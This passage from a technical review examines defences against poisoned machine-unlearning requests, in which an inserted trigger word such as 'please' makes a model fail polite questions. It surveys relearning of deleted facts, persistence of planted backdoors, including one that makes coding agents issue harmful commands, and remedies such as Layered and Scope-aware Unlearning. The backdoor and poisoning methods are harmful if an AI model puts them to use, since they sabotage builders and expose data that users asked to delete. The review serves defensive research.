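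An IDK score above the honest one means that fine-tuning repaired more than the damage from the attack. Honest unlearning damages a model too, and further training on similar questions and answers undoes some of that damage. So the honest runs are too lenient a baseline for the fine-tuned models. The right comparison would be a model that unlearned an honest request and then had the same fine-tuning, but Ren and colleagues didn't include one.

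A partial substitute is to compare plain and polite questions within the same fine-tuned model. After an honest request without fine-tuning, the trigger lowered the score by at most 0.062 points in any of the six combinations of model and method. These are the figures after a poisoned request:

| Model | Method | Drop caused by the trigger, no defence | Drop caused by the trigger, after fine-tuning |
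|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | GD | 0.592 | 0.127 |
| LLaMA | NPO | 0.548 | 0.530 |
| LLaMA | IDK | 0.410 | 0.060 |
| Mistral | GD | 0.322 | 0.336 |
| Mistral | NPO | 0.572 | 0.564 |
| Mistral | IDK | 0.323 | 0.121 |

By this measure, only LLaMA with IDK returned to normal. LLaMA with GD looked almost fully repaired compared with the honest run, but it still scored 0.127 points lower when a question contained the trigger. Mistral with GD improved on polite questions but slightly more on plain ones, so the drop stayed about the same.

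IDK was probably the easiest to repair because, as the probability scores suggested, a poisoned IDK request mostly teaches the model to begin a refusal and leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Any training on ordinary answers counteracts this. The NPO result is harder to explain. GD lowers the probability of the same answers more aggressively than NPO does, yet its damage on LLaMA was far easier to undo. Ren and colleagues offer no explanation.

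Fine-tuning on ordinary, answerable questions that contained the trigger word might have helped NPO, since the model would then be trained to answer them. A developer wouldn't know which word was the trigger, but could include many common ones. The preprint doesn't report whether "please" appeared in its fine-tuning set, how large the set was or how long the training lasted.

The failure with NPO would also be easy to miss, because a test on ordinary prompts would suggest that fine-tuning had worked. After fine-tuning, LLaMA with NPO scored 0.751 on plain questions, slightly above the 0.734 it scored after an honest unlearning request, but only 0.221 on polite ones. Mistral scored 0.566 on plain questions and 0.002 on polite ones.

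### Whether the deleted answers came back

Ren and colleagues' main objection to clean fine-tuning is that it undoes the deletion. They had reason to expect this because earlier work had found that training on unrelated data can restore unlearned knowledge. Their evidence is the forget score, which rose from 0.087 to 0.343 on LLaMA and from 0.032 to 0.304 on Mistral.

To judge that rise, the builder would need the score of a model retrained on every TOFU author except the forgotten ones. Such a model can guess many of the words in answers about the forgotten authors because it has learned the style of TOFU answers.

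Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, trained such a model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is at least very close to the LLaMA model in the defence test, and used the same 10% split. It scored 0.39 on the forgotten authors, compared with 0.99 for a model trained on all the authors. Their OLMo-2-7B model, also trained without the forgotten authors, scored 0.37. In *Cascade* (2026), three smaller models that were never trained on those authors scored 0.37, 0.38 and 0.43 on this split. The figures in *Simplicity Prevails* (2024), whose code Ren and colleagues built on, work out to 0.39 for a Llama-2 model on the 5% split.

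So LLaMA's forget score of 0.343 after fine-tuning is slightly lower than that of a similar model that never saw the answers. Results are similar for the individual methods, with forget scores after fine-tuning of 0.310 to 0.362 on LLaMA and 0.220 to 0.368 on Mistral. No score seems to be available for a Mistral 7B that never saw the answers, so the comparison for Mistral uses other models.

The undefended scores were the odd ones, such as 0.008 after GD and 0.029 after IDK. If fine-tuning only taught those models to attempt the questions again, their scores would rise towards 0.39 even if they recovered no facts.

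None of this shows that the knowledge stayed away. An average of 0.34 can come about in quite different ways. One model guesses at every question and scores about 0.34 each time. Another has recovered a third of the answers word for word, scoring 0.99 on those, and refuses the rest, scoring 0.02. Its average is

$$0.33 \times 0.99 + 0.67 \times 0.02 \approx 0.34.$$

The user who asked for the deletion would care a great deal which of these the builder had released.

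Rezaei and colleagues' results include a real case of this kind. They asked GPT-4o to compare each unlearned model's answer with the never-trained model's answer, the true answer and several false ones, and to pick the one closest in meaning. Two unlearning methods left almost the same forget score on the Llama model, 0.40 and 0.41, but GPT-4o picked the true answer for 18% of the questions with one of them, a version of the team's own method, MSA, and for 54% with the other, an existing method called UNDIAL.

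*Cascade* shows that when the questions vary, ROUGE-L only weakly separates models that know the facts from models that don't. Across five ways of asking for the same facts, a model trained on the forgotten authors averaged 0.445 and a model never trained on them averaged 0.304, a ratio of less than 1.5. The share of responses containing the exact answer differed by a factor of almost thirty, at 9.27% for the trained model and 0.32% for the other. Exact matching is a strict test, so even the trained model's share was low.

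Ren and colleagues report only ROUGE-L for the filtered and fine-tuned runs, although for the undefended runs they also measured the probability the model assigned to the correct answers. They could have measured this for the filtered and fine-tuned runs too, using the models they already had. If fine-tuning had made the forgotten answers much more probable than they are under a model never trained on them, that would be good evidence that the knowledge was returning.

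*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) includes another control that would have helped. It takes models that never saw the forgotten TOFU authors, trains them further on the retain data and measures extraction strength, which is higher when a model can complete an answer exactly after being given less of it. On the 10% split, the score went from 0.060 to 0.059 for a small Llama model and from 0.063 to 0.064 for a larger one, so further training on other authors made almost no difference to models that had nothing to recover. If the same training clearly raised an unlearned model's extraction strength, the model probably still contained some of the deleted material.

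For Mistral, Ren and colleagues compare the forget score of 0.304 with the benign-trigger utility of 0.213 and conclude that fine-tuning reversed the deletion more than it reversed the attack. But the two scores come from different questions and have different reference points. A model that knows none of the answers could get a forget score of 0.304, whereas 0.213 is less than half of what Mistral scored on polite questions after an honest request. The figures show that fine-tuning failed to repair Mistral on average, but they don't establish that it also brought the deleted facts back.

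### What "ineffective" can mean after one experiment

Filtering did not stop the attack in this setting. It left benign-trigger utility at about half the honest level on LLaMA and well under half on Mistral, and most of the improvement probably came from unlearning less. Ren and colleagues tested only filtering by loss, at one threshold, so this conclusion doesn't cover filtering based on word counts over the whole file.

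Clean fine-tuning is better described as unreliable. It almost eliminated the attack's effect in one of the six combinations, reduced it considerably in two others (LLaMA with GD and Mistral with IDK) and left NPO as vulnerable as before. Since NPO is one of the standard methods, a builder can't rely on fine-tuning as a general protection. But a builder who uses IDK has reason to consider it, if a better test than ROUGE-L confirms that the deletion survives. Ren and colleagues' own remedy, which changes the unlearning objective, averaged 0.262 on Mistral, not far above the 0.213 for fine-tuning.

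They also say fine-tuning takes too many resources to be practical, but give no figures. Unlearning in these experiments took ten passes over at most 400 forget examples, and a second run of about that length would take little computation compared with retraining the model. The objection would be stronger for a large commercial model, where the builder might need far more clean data to cover everything users ask about.

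The choice of fine-tuning data may have made the results look better or worse than they would be in practice. The data was about invented authors, so it closely resembled both the deleted material and the third of the utility test that asks about the remaining invented authors. This probably helped the model recover on those questions, but it may also have encouraged the model to start answering questions about the deleted authors. Training on general text or everyday questions could have changed both scores, and nobody has tried either against this attack. The test also didn't include the real people in RWKU or combine filtering with fine-tuning.

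No one seems to have published a repeat of either test since. The most likely place for one was *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Chen, Zhao and colleagues built requests that make such a model give a wrong answer with a plausible argument for it. An attempt counts as a success only if the answer is wrong and another language model judges the reasoning to be consistent with it.

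In one version, the attacker selects genuine training records for deletion; in another, the attacker adds a short string of tokens to each record. On a film-review sentiment task with 5% of the data unlearned, the added string succeeded about three times as often as a random string of the same length. Chen and colleagues also attacked ordinary language models on TOFU. Deleting the selected records from a Mistral model, with a method that scrambles internal representations, almost completely destroyed its answers to the targeted questions, while deleting the same number of random records lowered its score on those questions by about 38%.

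These random baselines are the only comparisons in the study. It tests neither a filter nor clean fine-tuning, and it states that nobody had studied malicious unlearning requests against language models before, which overlooks the Stealthy Attack. Ren and colleagues' results don't easily apply to its attacks. When the attacker only selects genuine records, a filter has no altered text to find. The added string could be easier to catch than "please", because the attacker picks its tokens for their effect on the model and not for how they read. But the filter would have to score the wording of the whole example. One that scores only the answer could miss the string, as it missed the polite questions.

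## Why fine-tuning on clean data can bring back what was forgotten

Clean fine-tuning trains the model to answer questions normally, so it counteracts the deletion as well as the attack. Ren and colleagues' forget scores couldn't show whether the deleted facts had come back. Other researchers have used more sensitive tests to study this effect, called relearning, but almost always after honest deletion requests.

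### What brings forgotten names back

The most detailed measurements come from Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. They took a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters that had learned all of TOFU's invented authors and made it unlearn ten of them. They tested the model by asking for a forgotten author's full name, given details such as the place and date of birth.

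They then trained the unlearned model further on harmless questions and answers. In some runs, the questions were about the same ten authors but never asked for a name. One, for example, asked where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. In other runs, the questions asked for full names, but only of authors the model was supposed to remember. The table gives the share of forgotten names the model produced exactly.

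| Training steps | Other questions about the same authors | Name questions about different authors |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 23 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 35 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 47 | 0 | 0.7 |

Each step used 16 examples, so the model had recovered most of the names after about 370 examples, counting repeats. There were only ten forgotten authors, so the difference between 0.8 and 0.7 is probably one name. When GPT-4o judged the answers instead, the rate reached 0.9 at step 23 and 1.0 at step 35.

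Yoon and colleagues gave the same further training to a model that had never seen the ten authors, and it produced none of their names at any step. The names therefore did not come from the new training data, so the unlearned model must still have contained them.

Yoon and colleagues conclude that shared sentence structure causes relearning more than shared topic does. They measure structure with

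$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)},$$

where $d$ is the number of single-character edits that turn one sentence into the other and $|s|$ is a sentence's length in characters. Name questions about different authors averaged 0.45 against the test questions, and other questions about the same authors averaged 0.23.

But the name questions resemble the test in more than wording. Both go from a description to a name, while the same-author questions go from a name to something else. Language models often fail to reverse a fact they learned in one direction. After training on sentences that gave an author's name and birthplace, the model that had never seen the ten authors still couldn't supply the name from the birthplace. So the experiment shows that practising the same kind of question revives the names, but it doesn't show how much of the effect is due to grammar.

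Yoon and colleagues used gradient ascent to make an ordinary Llama 2 model unlearn Harry Potter trivia. Further training on a passage about Harry Potter barely raised its scores on ten trivia questions, even though the passage contained at least partial answers to five of them. Training on trivia about Frodo Baggins, Sherlock Holmes and other characters raised the scores a lot, sometimes above their level before unlearning. Recovered memory alone can't explain scores above the original level, so the model had probably also got better at answering trivia.

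The other experiment helps show whether fine-tuning brings back the forgotten information or only gives the model practice with the test format. The forgotten text was a passage from a scientific review about enzymes that help regulate blood pressure. One training set copied the passage's sentences but replaced the key terms with nonsense, and another copied the form of the test questions. Training on the nonsense passage restored the forgotten information almost completely after about 24 steps, while training on the question-like set restored much less. Practice with the test format therefore doesn't fully explain the recovery. However, the nonsense passage still named one of the enzymes, so it was still related to the topic.

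### How earlier work explained relearning

Earlier researchers had put more weight on subject matter. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu and colleagues (2024) made a model unlearn a passage from a Harry Potter novel, then trained it on general descriptions of the characters, after which it reproduced the passage. In *BLUR*, the benchmark for mixed prompts, several of the same researchers sorted training texts by how closely they related to the forgotten material and found that the model recovered more of that material when trained on closer texts.

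Yoon and colleagues noticed that those texts had different lengths, so a single pass through a longer one gave the model more training steps. When they gave every text the same number of steps and took the best score along the way, most of the ordering disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, even "lorem ipsum", the dummy Latin used as filler, brought back about as much as passages about Harry Potter. They measured this by ROUGE-L overlap with the model's old answers, which also rises when a damaged model starts writing normally again. The result is therefore a reason not to assume that irrelevant data is safe, but it doesn't prove that filler restores facts.

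In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) reversed the unlearning of business questions by training the model on other subjects, such as chemistry. Chemistry was also among the subjects to be forgotten, according to *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025), which reused the question categories. The procedure trains the model on one part of the forgotten material and tests it on the rest, and it shows that relearning one part tends to bring back the others. The result is often cited as recovery from unrelated subjects, but it is weaker evidence about clean data that was never in the forget set.

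### Why the names were still there

Yoon and colleagues also looked at which words unlearning had suppressed. They divided each forgotten answer into its stock phrasing ("The full name of the author is") and the name itself, and compared the model's average prediction loss on the two:

$$\text{loss ratio} = \frac{L_{\text{phrasing}}}{L_{\text{name}}}.$$

The ratio rose throughout unlearning, so the model was losing the stock phrasing faster than the names. When given the phrasing and left to continue, the model produced the right name about 90% of the time, however long the unlearning had lasted.

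This explains why questions about other authors are so effective. They make the stock phrasing likely again, and the old name follows. It also fits a point in Shankar and colleagues' survey, that gradient ascent adds a new change on top of the original training rather than reversing it. Rewording the forget data into varied forms before unlearning largely prevented the recovery in Yoon and colleagues' tests.

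Refusal training (IDK) was especially fragile. Models unlearned with IDK stopped giving the names earlier than models unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO, but fine-tuning on name questions restored nearly all of the names within a few steps. IDK was also the easiest method to repair in Ren and colleagues' test, probably for the same reason, since training that removes the refusal from polite questions also tends to remove it from the deleted ones.

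### Choosing the clean data

A standard approximation shows what the builder is trying to achieve. After one small training step on clean data,

$$L(\theta') \approx L(\theta) - \eta\, g_L \cdot g_{\text{clean}}.$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss on some set of answers, $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are its parameters before and after the step, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The gradients of $L$ and of the loss on the clean data are $g_L$ and $g_{\text{clean}}$. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their product is positive and $L$ falls, so those answers become more likely. Yoon and colleagues measured this agreement in the unlearned models and found that the gradients of the name questions were much closer to those of the forgotten questions than the gradients of the same-author questions were.

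The builder therefore wants clean data whose gradient aligns with that of correct answers to questions containing the attacker's word, but not with that of the forgotten answers. Such data is hard to find when the two sets have similar questions and answers. Judging by Yoon and colleagues' evidence, the invented authors in Ren and colleagues' fine-tuning data were close to the riskiest choice available.

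Retain data is the obvious alternative because the builder already has it. But it often resembles the forget data, and *KUDA* (2026), a paper on a newer unlearning method, cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on the retain data alone restored forgotten information. The name questions that restored knowledge of TOFU's forgotten authors were also retain data. Everyday questions full of common words look safer if their wording differs from the request's. The builder can compare the gradients of candidate data and forget data before training. But this comparison approximates the effect of only a small training step, so low agreement at the start doesn't guarantee a safe run.

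Using less data would help only if the attacker's association faded before the facts returned. In the TOFU test, 11 steps of fine-tuning brought back two in ten forgotten names, and 23 steps brought back eight in ten. Training fewer parameters may not help either. Yoon and colleagues found that LoRA recovered forgotten names faster than full training did, although they used a learning rate at least fifty times higher for LoRA.

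Choosing when to stop fine-tuning is difficult because the builder doesn't know the attacker's word and can't easily tell when its effect has gone. The builder can test for returning facts at regular intervals, provided it is allowed to keep the forget data. It should also test the unlearned model before fine-tuning by supplying the first words of the forgotten answers. If the model completes them correctly, it still holds facts that fine-tuning could bring back. Stopping at the first sign of returning facts protects the deletion but may leave the attack in place.

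### How fast planted behaviour fades

Nobody seems to have tracked the effect of a poisoned unlearning request step by step through clean training. The closest evidence comes from studies of backdoors that an attacker planted through ordinary training. The comparison makes sense if unlearning is a kind of accidental backdoor training, as Dang and colleagues argue.

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in three small models that made them refuse to answer when they saw a string of rare tokens. This is the closest match in behaviour to a poisoned IDK request, after which "please" has much the same effect. They then fine-tuned the models on clean film reviews, the same task they had used to plant the backdoor.

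*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used larger models that write software. A comment in the code triggered the backdoor and made the model issue a harmful command. The clean training was 3,000 updates on successful coding sessions. The table covers the basic version of each backdoor.

| Study | Model | Attack success before clean training | After |
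|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 100% | 70% |
| Cui and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 87% | 4% |
| Cui and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 46% | 0% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion | 100% | 8% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 100% | 20% |
| Zhan and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder, 30 billion | 100% | 7% |

Clean training clearly weakens ordinary backdoors, but it eliminated only one of the six, and that one had worked less than half the time before the training. In Zhan and colleagues' runs, the backdoor's success rate didn't fall steadily, so it could be low at one checkpoint and higher at a later one. More clean training on the 7-billion-parameter model lowered the rate further, but not to zero.

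Some backdoors last much longer. Zhan and colleagues compared backdoors that differed mainly in how strongly the model had learned to link the trigger to the response. After clean training, the backdoor with the weakest link still worked 23% of the time, and the one with the strongest worked up to 95% of the time. A gradient that aligned with the clean data's gradient also helped a backdoor survive. Cui and colleagues designed backdoors to persist, and these still worked 99% to 100% of the time after fine-tuning on film reviews and then on code and mathematics.

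The way poisoned examples are mixed into the training data can also affect how quickly a backdoor fades during later training on clean data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger. They then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the backdoor faded slowly. Every mixture had first produced almost perfect attack success, but the success rate then fell at different speeds. With one mixture, it fell faster than with another but was higher after 3,000 steps. Because they had tested only three mixtures, Souly and colleagues declined to say why.

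These figures are discouraging compared with the relearning results. Forgotten names returned within a few dozen steps, while planted behaviour sometimes remained after thousands. The models, learning rates and amounts of data per step all differ, so this comparison is only rough.

### How far the backdoor results carry over

Several differences suggest that an association made by unlearning should fade faster than a planted backdoor. The attacker in Ren and colleagues' experiment reworded about 130 questions, while Zhan and colleagues planted their backdoor with 2,345 pairs of examples, each showing the same context with and without the trigger. Such pairs train a model to misbehave only when the trigger appears, and a poisoned deletion request contains nothing like them. The attacker's word is also common, so ordinary clean data will often include it in questions with normal answers. Backdoor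 triggers are usually rare, so clean data almost never includes examples that directly contradict them.

Yet in the one direct test, the trigger did almost as much harm under NPO after fine-tuning as before. The IDK results look more like those for Cui and colleagues' refusal backdoor, which nearly vanished in two of three models. Perhaps the damage from NPO lasts because NPO, unlike IDK, doesn't teach the model a particular reply that ordinary answers can replace, and fine-tuning on one set of questions may not make the right answers to another set more likely. This is a guess, and the backdoor studies can't test it because their triggers all produce a definite response.

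*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) describes a more active kind of clean-up, in which the defender plants a second backdoor, with a known trigger, in a model that might already contain an unknown one. This alone erased about 56% of the unknown backdoors. Training the model to behave normally on the known trigger then removed almost all the rest. Traces of the original trigger remained in the model's internal layers, but they no longer led to the harmful action.

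A builder could try the same with a forgetting request, by tying a word of its own choice to refusals and then training that link away. It wouldn't need to know the attacker's word. But the experiments didn't involve deleted data, and training a model not to refuse is what brought back the forgotten names after IDK.

### Unlearning that resists further training

If the deletion could survive clean training, the builder could fine-tune for as long as the attacker's association lasted. Qian and colleagues designed Layered Unlearning with the first half of that in mind. They suspect that ordinary unlearning adds a single mechanism that suppresses all the forgotten material, so that retraining on any part of it releases everything. Their method splits the forget data into $k$ parts, $F_1$ to $F_k$, and unlearns them in stages. At stage $i$ it computes

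$$\theta_i = U(\theta_{i-1},\; F_1 \cup \dots \cup F_i,\; R \cup F_{i+1} \cup \dots \cup F_k),$$

where $U$ is any unlearning method, the second entry is the data to forget and the third is the data to retain, with $R$ as the ordinary retain data. With three parts, the model first forgets the first while still answering questions about the other two, then forgets the first two while keeping the third, and finally forgets all three. The hope is that each stage adds a separate suppressing mechanism.

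They tested it on Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, using dates of world events and MMLU questions on subjects such as geography and business. The underlying method scrambles the model's internal representations. After unlearning, they retrained the model on one third of the forgotten material, using either multiple-choice questions or plain text, and measured accuracy on another third, where guessing would score 0.25.

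| Material | Retrained on | Tested on | Ordinary unlearning | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Last third, questions | First third | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Dates | First third, questions | Last third | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| MMLU | Last third, questions | First third | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| MMLU | Last third, text | First third | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| MMLU | Middle third, questions | First third | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| MMLU | Middle third, text | First third | 0.65 | 0.54 |
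| MMLU | First third, text | Last third | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The protection works mainly in one direction. Material that the model forgot first stays fairly well hidden when somebody retrains it on what it forgot last, but material it forgot last gets little or no protection when somebody retrains it on what it forgot first. On MMLU, retraining on plain text also gets past the layers more easily than retraining on questions. The method takes more computation and needs careful tuning at every stage. Qian and colleagues retrained on part of the forgotten data, so they didn't measure what a builder's clean data would do, and they say they leave harmless fine-tuning unaddressed.

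Other methods try to make the forgetting itself more robust. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes work that looks for parameters where small changes have little effect on the loss, in the hope that later training won't easily undo the forgetting. *SAUL* (2026) combines this idea with a rule that stops unlearning once the model meets a set standard of forgetting, but warns that a model can meet such a standard and still reveal the material after relearning. The method in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* instead trains against a probe, a small classifier used to detect the forgotten knowledge in the model's hidden representations. It reportedly resists relearning better than existing methods.

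None of this makes clean fine-tuning a reliable defense against a poisoned request. The forgetting loss doesn't distinguish the deletion from the learned link between "please" and failed answers, so a method that keeps this loss low during later training could make both harder to undo. The deletion would then last, but the model would also keep failing polite questions even after fine-tuning on clean data.

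Layered Unlearning might behave differently. If the builder splits the file at random, every part contains polite questions. While the model forgets the first part, it must keep answering polite questions in the others, which weakens "please" as a signal to forget. The polite questions in the file don't all become forget data until the last stage. The attacker's association would then form mainly in the last layer, which Qian and colleagues found easiest to undo, and clean fine-tuning might remove the association while leaving the earlier layers intact.

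That is inferred from the algorithm, because Qian and colleagues didn't test a poisoned request. No one appears to have published a test of any relearning-resistant method against one. A fairly simple experiment would be to unlearn the same poisoned file with an ordinary method and a resistant one, fine-tune both models on the same clean data, and separately track recall of the forgotten facts and answers to the polite questions at each step.

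## Rewriting the forget data or changing how the model unlearns it

Some protections don't require the builder to find the poisoned examples. The builder can reword every example in the request, replace the user's text with its own, or change the loss so that an inserted word does less harm. Ren and colleagues tested one change to the loss, Scope-aware Unlearning, against their own attack. The other proposals below come from research on honest deletions or accidental damage, so their effect on an attacker's inserted word has to be inferred.

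### Varying the sentence structure

Yoon and colleagues blamed relearning largely on the repetitive sentence structure of the forget data, so they varied that structure before unlearning. They asked GPT-4o for several paraphrases of each question about a forgotten author's name. They threw out paraphrases that changed the meaning or added a fact, and then those too similar in structure to the others. For example, they replaced a question asking for the full name of an author, given a place and date of birth, with one that begins "Someone born in Kuwait City on September 8, 1956" and ends with "do you know who it was?"

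Unlearning on reworded questions worked well against relearning. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on these questions, later training on name questions about other authors brought back none of the forgotten names. Giving the model the opening words of the answer still revealed about 90% of the names after ordinary unlearning, but 30% after 25 steps on the reworded questions and none at later checkpoints. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, paraphrased the questions nearly as well as GPT-4o.

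The model also lost less of its other knowledge, partly because it forgot the names in fewer steps. Its ROUGE score on the remaining invented authors was 0.405, compared with 0.104 after unlearning with the original questions. A score of 0.405 is still a heavy loss for a model that had learned those answers.

Yoon and colleagues didn't test a poisoned request. What rewording would do to one depends on how much more often the attacker's word $w$ appears in the forget data than in the retain data:

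$$\frac{P(w \mid \text{forget})}{P(w \mid \text{retain})}.$$

A word is useless as a signal to forget if it is about as common in the forget questions as in the retain questions. Suppose "please" appears in 33% of the forget questions and 1% of the retain questions, a ratio of 33. A paraphraser can drop "please" without changing the meaning, so the check on meaning wouldn't restore it. If the paraphraser removes it from nine in ten of the forget questions that contain it, the ratio falls to 3.3. That should weaken the attack, though no experiment shows whether 3.3 is low enough to stop it.

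Paraphrasing can also introduce repeated phrases into the forget data. Yoon and colleagues give nine example rewordings. Three contain "do you know" or "do you happen to know", the same rate at which the attacker inserted "please", and two more contain "any idea". If the retain questions keep their original wording, a phrase like "do you know" could become a signal to forget even without an attacker. Standard utility tests would probably miss this because few of their questions use such conversational phrasing.

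A builder worried about poisoning should therefore run the same paraphraser over the retain data too. The paraphraser's habits, such as adding or removing "please", would then appear about equally often in both datasets. This takes more compute because the retain data is usually much larger than the request, but the builder could reword only the retain examples that the unlearning run uses.

### Letting the builder write the forget data

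*From Anchors to Supervision* presents a more drastic method, MAGE, which takes only a name or a one-line description from the user. The paper cites the Stealthy Attack as one reason to distrust forget data that users supply.

MAGE starts by finding out what the model remembers. It asks the model ten times to write a few short statements about the target, extracts the names, dates and titles from the replies, and scores each item $v$ by how often it comes up:

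$$s(v) = \frac{\text{replies that mention } v}{10}.$$

An item that comes up only once is probably noise, so MAGE keeps only items that score at least 0.2 for real people or 0.3 for TOFU's invented authors. It then asks the model how each remaining item relates to the target, which produces further items. It does this for two or three rounds to build a network of associated facts.

Random walks through the network select pairs of linked items. For each pair, the model writes a sentence about the target and turns it into a question whose answer is the target's name, such as "Which artist released Blank Space in 2014?" for Taylor Swift. MAGE also writes questions about people connected to the target, such as Ed Sheeran, which can serve as retain data. Building the network takes about 88 rounds of questioning for a famous person and 14 for an invented author, or roughly 880 and 140 queries at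 ten per round.

The main experiment compared MAGE with three other sources of forget data, using eight famous people from the RWKU benchmark and a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters. RWKU's own questions and ELUDe both draw on Wikipedia and a GPT-4 model, while DirectQA is made by prompting the model for questions and answers about the target. The scores are ROUGE-L recall on facts about the target (lower is better) and on facts about related people and things (higher is better).

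| Source of forget data | NPO: target | NPO: related | GD: target | GD: related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.678 | 0.690 | 0.678 | 0.690 |
| RWKU | 0.640 | 0.651 | 0.526 | 0.645 |
| ELUDe | 0.369 | 0.453 | 0.504 | 0.581 |
| DirectQA | 0.684 | 0.679 | 0.609 | 0.671 |
| MAGE | 0.330 | 0.404 | 0.486 | 0.584 |

MAGE produced the most forgetting under both methods without any outside data, but it also did a lot of damage to related knowledge. Under NPO, which ran here without retain data, the score for the target fell by 0.348 and the score for related facts by 0.286. Under GD, which used MAGE's questions about related people as retain data, the score for related facts fell about half as much as the score for the target.

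MAGE's questions and answers don't have to be factually correct. GPT-4 labelled each of them as correct or incorrect, and gradient ascent gave almost the same results with mixtures from 0% to 100% correct. The builder needs material that matches what the model has memorized, including its mistakes.

MAGE did worse on TOFU, where the experimenters unlearned only two authors. With NPO, the forget score fell from 0.949 to 0.249 using MAGE's questions and to 0.034 using the benchmark's own. Zero isn't the target, so the gap doesn't prove that MAGE forgot too little. The questions generated for one author are more informative, because they covered his birthplace, birth year, genre, award and several books but missed his gender and his parents' jobs. A user who had written the request could have listed those. Private individuals probably resemble the invented authors more than they resemble Taylor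 Swift, since a model has learned only a few scattered facts about them.

*From Anchors to Supervision* reports no test on a poisoned request, but the method's effect on the Stealthy Attack is fairly clear. The attacker's "please" never enters the training data because the builder discards the sentences that contain it. The attacker could add extra words only to the description, which a builder can limit to a name and an identifying fact.

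Accidental triggers are still possible because one set of prompts generates all the forget questions and may overuse certain words. Using the questions about related people as retain data reduces this risk. They come from the same process, so a word like "which" should be about as common in them as in the forget questions.

A short request makes it easier to check that the person asking has the right to make it. But the attacker still chooses whom to delete, so this doesn't stop Li and colleagues' attack, which uses legitimate deletions to harm a related target. Their defence, Superposition-Aware Unlearning Protection, adds protective steps before and after unlearning and leaves the unlearning method unchanged. It works with methods that take the name of a person or thing as the request, so a builder could in principle combine it with MAGE.

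MAGE also can't replace every kind of request. When someone wants a particular email or medical record removed, the builder can't tell from a name alone which facts in the model came from that document.

### Scope-aware Unlearning

Ren and colleagues leave the user's file as it is and add a term to the objective. Scope-aware Unlearning joins forget prompts to retain prompts, which gives the model the examples it otherwise lacks, of prompts that contain a signal to forget and still deserve a normal answer:

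$$\min_\theta\; L_u(\theta) + \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r,\; x_f\in D_f}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x_f \oplus x)\big].$$

$L_u$ is the original objective, including its forgetting and retaining losses. $x_f$ is a prompt from the forget data, $x$ and $y$ are a retain prompt and its answer, $\oplus$ denotes concatenation, and $\eta$ is the weight of the new term.

Suppose the poisoned file contains the question "Could you please tell me who wrote *Watermelon on the Moon*?" and the retain data contains "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" with the answer "In Paris." The new term puts the two questions into one prompt and trains the model to reply "In Paris." If the model gives this reply a probability of 0.01, the loss is $-\log 0.01 \approx 4.6$, which $\eta = 5$ scales to a penalty of 23. At a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.5. The penalty therefore pushes the model strongly to keep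 answering when both the title and "please" are in the prompt. The target reply doesn't answer the question about the book, so the term doesn't train the model to give the forgotten answer.

The builder doesn't need to identify the attacker's word, because the joined prompts are made with forget prompts from the submitted file. If an attacker puts "please" into a third of those forget prompts, about a third of the joined prompts will contain it too. Poisoning more of the file therefore also creates more examples that counteract the poison.

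The next table shows the results for the larger TOFU request. The last two columns compare poisoned runs without and with the scope term.

| Model | Method | Benign-trigger utility, honest request | Poisoned | Poisoned, with scope term | Clean utility | Forget score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | GD | 0.683 | 0.160 | 0.684 | 0.752 → 0.750 | 0.008 → 0.199 |
| LLaMA | NPO | 0.732 | 0.217 | 0.734 | 0.765 → 0.763 | 0.225 → 0.256 |
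| LLaMA | IDK | 0.496 | 0.164 | 0.596 | 0.574 → 0.689 | 0.029 → 0.029 |
| Mistral | GD | 0.405 | 0.056 | 0.216 | 0.378 → 0.410 | 0.002 → 0.005 |
| Mistral | NPO | 0.556 | 0.012 | 0.198 | 0.584 → 0.438 | 0.068 → 0.007 |
| Mistral | IDK | 0.437 | 0.192 | 0.373 | 0.515 → 0.455 | 0.027 → 0.029 |

On LLaMA, the scope term brought benign-trigger utility back to the honest level or higher with all three methods. The NPO result is the most impressive, because clean fine-tuning had not helped LLaMA with NPO at all. Utility on polite questions rose from 0.217 to 0.734 with almost no loss of clean utility, and its standard deviation across five runs fell from 0.198 to 0.015. With the smaller request, the scope term recovered between 63% (NPO) and 86% (IDK) of the utility LLaMA had lost to the attack.

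Mistral did much worse. With NPO, benign-trigger utility rose only from 0.012 to 0.198, about a third of the way back to 0.556, and the standard deviation was 0.132, so some runs gained far more than others. Clean utility fell from 0.584 to 0.438. For the smaller request with NPO, polite questions scored 0.395 and plain ones 0.412, so the word "please" no longer made much difference. But plain questions had scored 0.566 without the scope term, so the gap narrowed partly because the model got worse at ordinary questions.

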